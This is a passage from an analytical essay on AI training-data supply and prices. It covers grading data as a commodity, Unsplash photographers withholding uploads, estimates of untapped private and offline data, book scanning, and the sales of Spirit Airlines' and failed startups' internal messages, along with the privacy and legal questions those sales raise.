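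Oderinwale and Kazlauskas hope that grades and standard contracts will let traders price data consistently, as they did for grain. Grading might help with quality, but it would not make datasets interchangeable. Unlike a miller who buys a second load of the same wheat, a developer who buys a second copy of the same dataset gains nothing.

A bet would therefore have to define its commodity narrowly, for example as a non-exclusive licence to train on a million tokens of newly written English. An independent laboratory could check how much the text lowers a standard model's loss. Both sides would also need a record of actual sale prices over the period.

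The bet is also hard to apply to training data because it needs a starting price. In 1980, $200 bought a definite quantity of copper, but developers collected most of their early training text for free. If the bet began with that free text, any later price would be an infinite percentage increase. Simon treated a rising price as a sign of scarcity, so by his own measure the move from free to paid text counts against him.

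Simon's supporters could reasonably reply that he excluded materials whose prices governments controlled because he wanted prices to reflect the market. Copyright is not a price control, but a licence fee can be partly a payment to avoid being sued. If a court ruled that training on copyrighted text requires permission, fees could jump suddenly even though the amount of text had not changed. The increase would reflect a legal right, so it would be weak evidence that good text was physically scarce.

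A bet could separate the two by tracking the cost of data that needs no permission from an existing rights holder, such as newly commissioned writing or scans of out-of-copyright books. It could also track how much developers spend on data to reach a fixed level of performance. That measure would reflect better filtering, repeated training and machine-generated substitutes, which are the responses Simon's argument relies on. Even then, a ten-year bet would settle little, as the history of the metals shows.

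### When contributors hold back

Simon's mechanism works because suppliers gain from selling more. But much of the writing and photography online comes from people who share it for free, and they may share less once they learn that companies are training AI on it. Christian Peukert and colleagues found evidence of this in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), a study of the free stock-photo platform Unsplash.

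In the summer of 2020 Unsplash, which has about 6 million images, released a dataset of 25,000 of them for commercial AI training. Researchers compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with others whose work was not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards, those in the dataset uploaded around 40% fewer new images than comparable users and were more likely to leave Unsplash altogether, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the university where one of the researchers works.

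The drop in uploads grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, as did people with more images in the dataset. Affected photographers were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the platform's paid service, which prohibits AI training. They may have wanted payment, control over their work, or both. The researchers estimate that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%.

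The photographers' activity on Instagram did not change significantly, which suggests that they had not moved their new work there or lost interest in sharing photographs. However, the researchers did not ask for their reasons, and people who post in online discussions may care less about AI training than people who hope to sell their pictures.

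## Private records, archives and other media not yet used

The public web holds only part of what people write, record and do. The rest consists of private digital records, undigitised archives, images and recordings, and unrecorded activity.

### Why the largest figures mislead

A common claim is that search engines cannot reach 96% to 99.8% of online data. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds networks for sharing private data, estimates in *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data. It puts the remainder at more than 180 zettabytes (180 billion terabytes) and says the total doubles every two years, but it does not explain how it reached these numbers.

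OpenMined's percentage is almost certainly correct, but it would be correct even if a model had been trained on the entire public web. By the figures Villalobos and colleagues used, all the text in Google's index totals less than 2 million gigabytes, or about 0.000001% of 180 zettabytes.

The percentage is so small because bytes measure storage, and text takes up very little of it. An hour of high-definition video might fill 2 gigabytes. If someone talks throughout at 150 words a minute, the transcript contains 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, and fills about 50 kilobytes, so the video takes up some 40,000 times as much space. Totals on the scale of zettabytes also tend to include backups, sensor readings and many copies of the same file, which would teach a language model little or nothing.

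The 96% claim about search engines has a similar problem. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that private messages and closed platforms would roughly triple the raw stock of text. That would put about two thirds of online text beyond search engines, far less than 96%. All these figures also describe resources, most of which are not reserves because developers have no right to use the data.

### Private digital records

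Of the four groups, private records are the closest substitute for web pages because much of the material is already digital text. Tripling the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web would add about 1,000 trillion, but filtering would remove a large part of that.

Chatbots are adding to this stock quickly. OpenMined reports that ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. If prompts average 50 tokens, which is a guess, a year of them would contain about 46 trillion tokens, more than the largest disclosed training set. Many prompts are repetitive or contain pasted text, so the useful amount is much smaller. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI can collect these prompts at almost no extra cost.

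Workplace records are harder to obtain, and developers only recently started buying them in earnest. Sales of these records are the best evidence of what private data costs.

### Archives that nobody has digitised

Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million distinct books. At 100,000 words each, they would contain about 17 trillion tokens, less than half of Llama 4 Scout's training set. Companies and libraries have already scanned many of these books. Letters, office files and government records would add more, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

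Printed books have become more attractive to AI developers now that so much of the web is machine-written. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* describes how ISBNdb, a company with a large book database, buys printed books in bulk for AI developers and promotes old books as free of AI-generated text. Toohey's *AI companies are buying up old books* (2026) reports that ISBNdb handles orders of 1,000 to 1 million books printed before 2022. Even a million books would supply only about 133 billion tokens, or one three-hundredth of Llama 4 Scout's training set.

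Buying used books is much cheaper than licensing them. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled, in a case against Anthropic, that buying printed books, scanning them and training on the scans was fair use, which requires no licence. If a used book costs $10 to buy and scan, a trillion tokens would cost about $75 million, compared with about $38 billion to license them at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title.

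Collecting training data rarely uses anything up, but destructive book scanning does, because it keeps the text as a digital file and destroys the paper copy. 404 Media reports that an Amazon site in Las Vegas scans large numbers of books this way (summarised in Willison 2026). The loss matters far more for a book with few surviving copies than for a common paperback.

### Images, audio and video

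Epoch AI's wider estimate runs from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, a 50-fold range. It is this wide partly because the number of tokens in a picture depends on how small the developer makes the pieces that software divides it into.

Some of the largest collections belong to companies that have lost most of their users. Photobucket, an image-hosting site that fell from 70 million users to 2 million, was negotiating in 2024 to license 13 billion photos and videos to technology companies for training generative AI models, according to Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*.

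Speech in a recording can make up for missing text because software can transcribe it, but it is less clear how far pictures can. A researcher could test this by training models on the same limited text, with and without added images, and comparing their errors in predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar test with code and found that adding Python helped. This is weak evidence that photographs would help as much, because code is already a written language, often with comments in English. A cautious estimate of the text supply would therefore count only the words in a recording.

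### Activity that nobody records

Unrecorded conversation is the largest potential source of data. If eight billion people each speak 10,000 words a day, they produce about 107 trillion tokens daily, and five days of conversation would match all the text on the indexed web. Almost none of it counts as a reserve, because hardly anyone would agree to be recorded.

Developers are recording physical activity on a smaller scale, mainly to train robots. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes one company that used more than a million hours of human video. Another turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of robot-usable data without recording any new human activity. Lorica argues that such footage needs a lot of processing before a robot can learn from it. These recordings do little to relieve a shortage of text, since people rarely describe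 aloud what they are doing with their hands.

### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, stopped flying in May 2026 and sold its remaining assets in bankruptcy. In August, Google won the auction for the airline's internal data with a bid of $10 million, beating Mercor's $7.5 million (Fortune, 2026). The data included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams chat messages, according to the court filing cited in Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026).

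Google paid less than 1.67 cents for each of the 600 million messages it bought from Spirit Airlines. 虎嗅网's *Spirit Airlines破产后内部数据被Google千万美元收购用于AI训练* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the figure of 1.67 cents, which is the full $10 million price divided by the number of messages. But that price also covered about 30 million lines of code and more than 175,000 employee records, as George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) notes.

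The records may have sold for even less, about 0.4 cents per item. A court filing released in November listed about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). This higher count may include many copies of the same email, and news reports after the sale's approval still used the lower count.

To compare this price with others, suppose that an average email has 200 words and an average Teams message 15. The 600 million messages would then contain about 37 billion tokens.

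| Source of text | Price and other assumptions | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed books | $5,000 for 100,000 words | $37,500 |
| Licensed video, counting only speech | $1 to $4 a minute, 150 words a minute | $5,000 to $20,000 |
| Newly recorded speech | $20 an hour, 150 words a minute | $1,700 |
| Spirit's messages | $10 million for 37 billion tokens | $270 |
| Used printed books | $10 to buy and scan each one | $75 |

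These rough figures, which leave out the cost of cleaning the data, suggest that quantity is a bigger obstacle than price to using workplace records. To match Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion training tokens, a developer would need the messages of about 1,100 companies like Spirit, which had some 17,000 employees when it closed. Using the higher message count, it would need about 80 such companies, before removing duplicates.

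Even if developers made the usable stock ten times larger, it would last only a little over three years longer with computation growing fourfold each year.

### Selling the archives of closed startups

Smaller sales have become common. SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, opened a marketplace for their code and workplace data in April 2026. The company had handled over 150 deals by October and expected to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary on Newsroom America. One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for his cryptocurrency startup's code and expected about $15,000 more for its files and messages. Earlier deals paid $10,000 to $100,000 per company, according to Forbes figures that Gizmodo repeated.

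Buyers also approach companies that have not failed. Eight days after the startup Warmly announced that HubSpot would acquire it, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's internal chats, code history, files and meeting transcripts. Warmly's founder turned down this and several similar offers, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 科创板日报. By August 2026, Protege, a company that prepares private data for sale, had handled at least $100 million in deals that year, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

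Individuals get offers too. In June Google invited some Android developers to sell the code of their apps and abandoned projects, SmarterArticles reports. *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a journalist's meeting with a "data procurement worker". SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the chatbot Grok, has discussed buying records from failed startups, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

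These sales are good evidence for Ferguson and Levin's argument that demand brings out data that nobody previously thought worth selling. But such payments give companies little reason to create larger archives. Spirit's employees wrote their emails to run an airline, and the $10 million was about a tenth of one percent of the roughly $9 billion Spirit owed when it filed for bankruptcy. No company will employ thousands of people to sell their messages at that price.

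### What the buyers want them for

Much of this data is not used for pre-training. Developers want models that can work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, and the public web seldom shows how people do their daily office work. The 科创板日报 report gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. A support ticket records the problem, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email contains the solution, and the code history shows what they changed.

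A company can use records like these to build a simulated workplace, often called a reinforcement-learning gym. It fills the simulation with realistic messages and files, gives an AI agent a task such as fixing the login problem, and scores the result. SimpleClosure lists both AI developers and builders of these environments among its buyers. Anthropic has reportedly planned to spend $1 billion on these environments, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*.

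For this purpose, an archive's value depends little on how many tokens it contains. Nick Heiner, who runs this work at the data company Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined if the conversations are varied and deep enough. A single archive could support many tasks, and an agent can attempt each one repeatedly. The purchases may therefore help developers depend less on new text, as Sutskever predicted, without adding much to its supply.

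It is still unclear whether real archives are worth the trouble. MIT Technology Review noted that no company had released tests comparing them with alternatives, such as workplaces invented by a model or a team of experts. Futurism adds that a failed company may be a poor example for an agent that is supposed to succeed in business. This objection applies more to copying a company's strategy than to learning how its staff fixed a broken login.

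### Privacy and the law

Spirit's sale excluded 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million records from its loyalty programme. The flight attendants' union objected that its members had been given no such protection, arguing in a passage quoted by Fortune that "employee data is far more confidential than the customer data". The sale also drew criticism from 121 federal lawmakers.

The union withdrew its objection on 9 November 2026 after Google accepted tighter terms (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor chosen jointly by Google and the union must review the data after personal details are removed. Google also promised not to try to identify anyone. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale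 on 17 November.

Removing personal details from 600 million messages is difficult. A message can identify its author without containing a name, for example by mentioning a particular flight, an illness and a home town. Deleting every such clue would also make the archive less useful, since an agent has to follow who asked for something and who approved it. Replacing each name with a consistent label preserves those links but makes people easier to identify. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to connect the details when a dataset gets copied, licensed or breached. The terms reported in August allowed the buyer to pass the data to third parties, according to ITPro.

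The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that no US federal law prohibits employers from selling workers' data. She thinks employers should need workers' express consent. Workers seldom share in the proceeds, which usually go to senior creditors and investors.

A proposed Washington state law, the Worker Data Privacy Act, would restrict employers from selling workplace communications for AI training or using them to train their own models. The bill's sponsor, Mary Fosse, says current state law lets employers treat their workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal". According to Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, the bill would also cover records without personal details. An agreement like the one between Google and the flight attendants would therefore not make a sale legal.

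European law is already stricter. Constantin points out that a failed company there cannot sell customer records it never had the right to sell. The same kind of startup message archive can therefore be a reserve in one country and only a resource in another.
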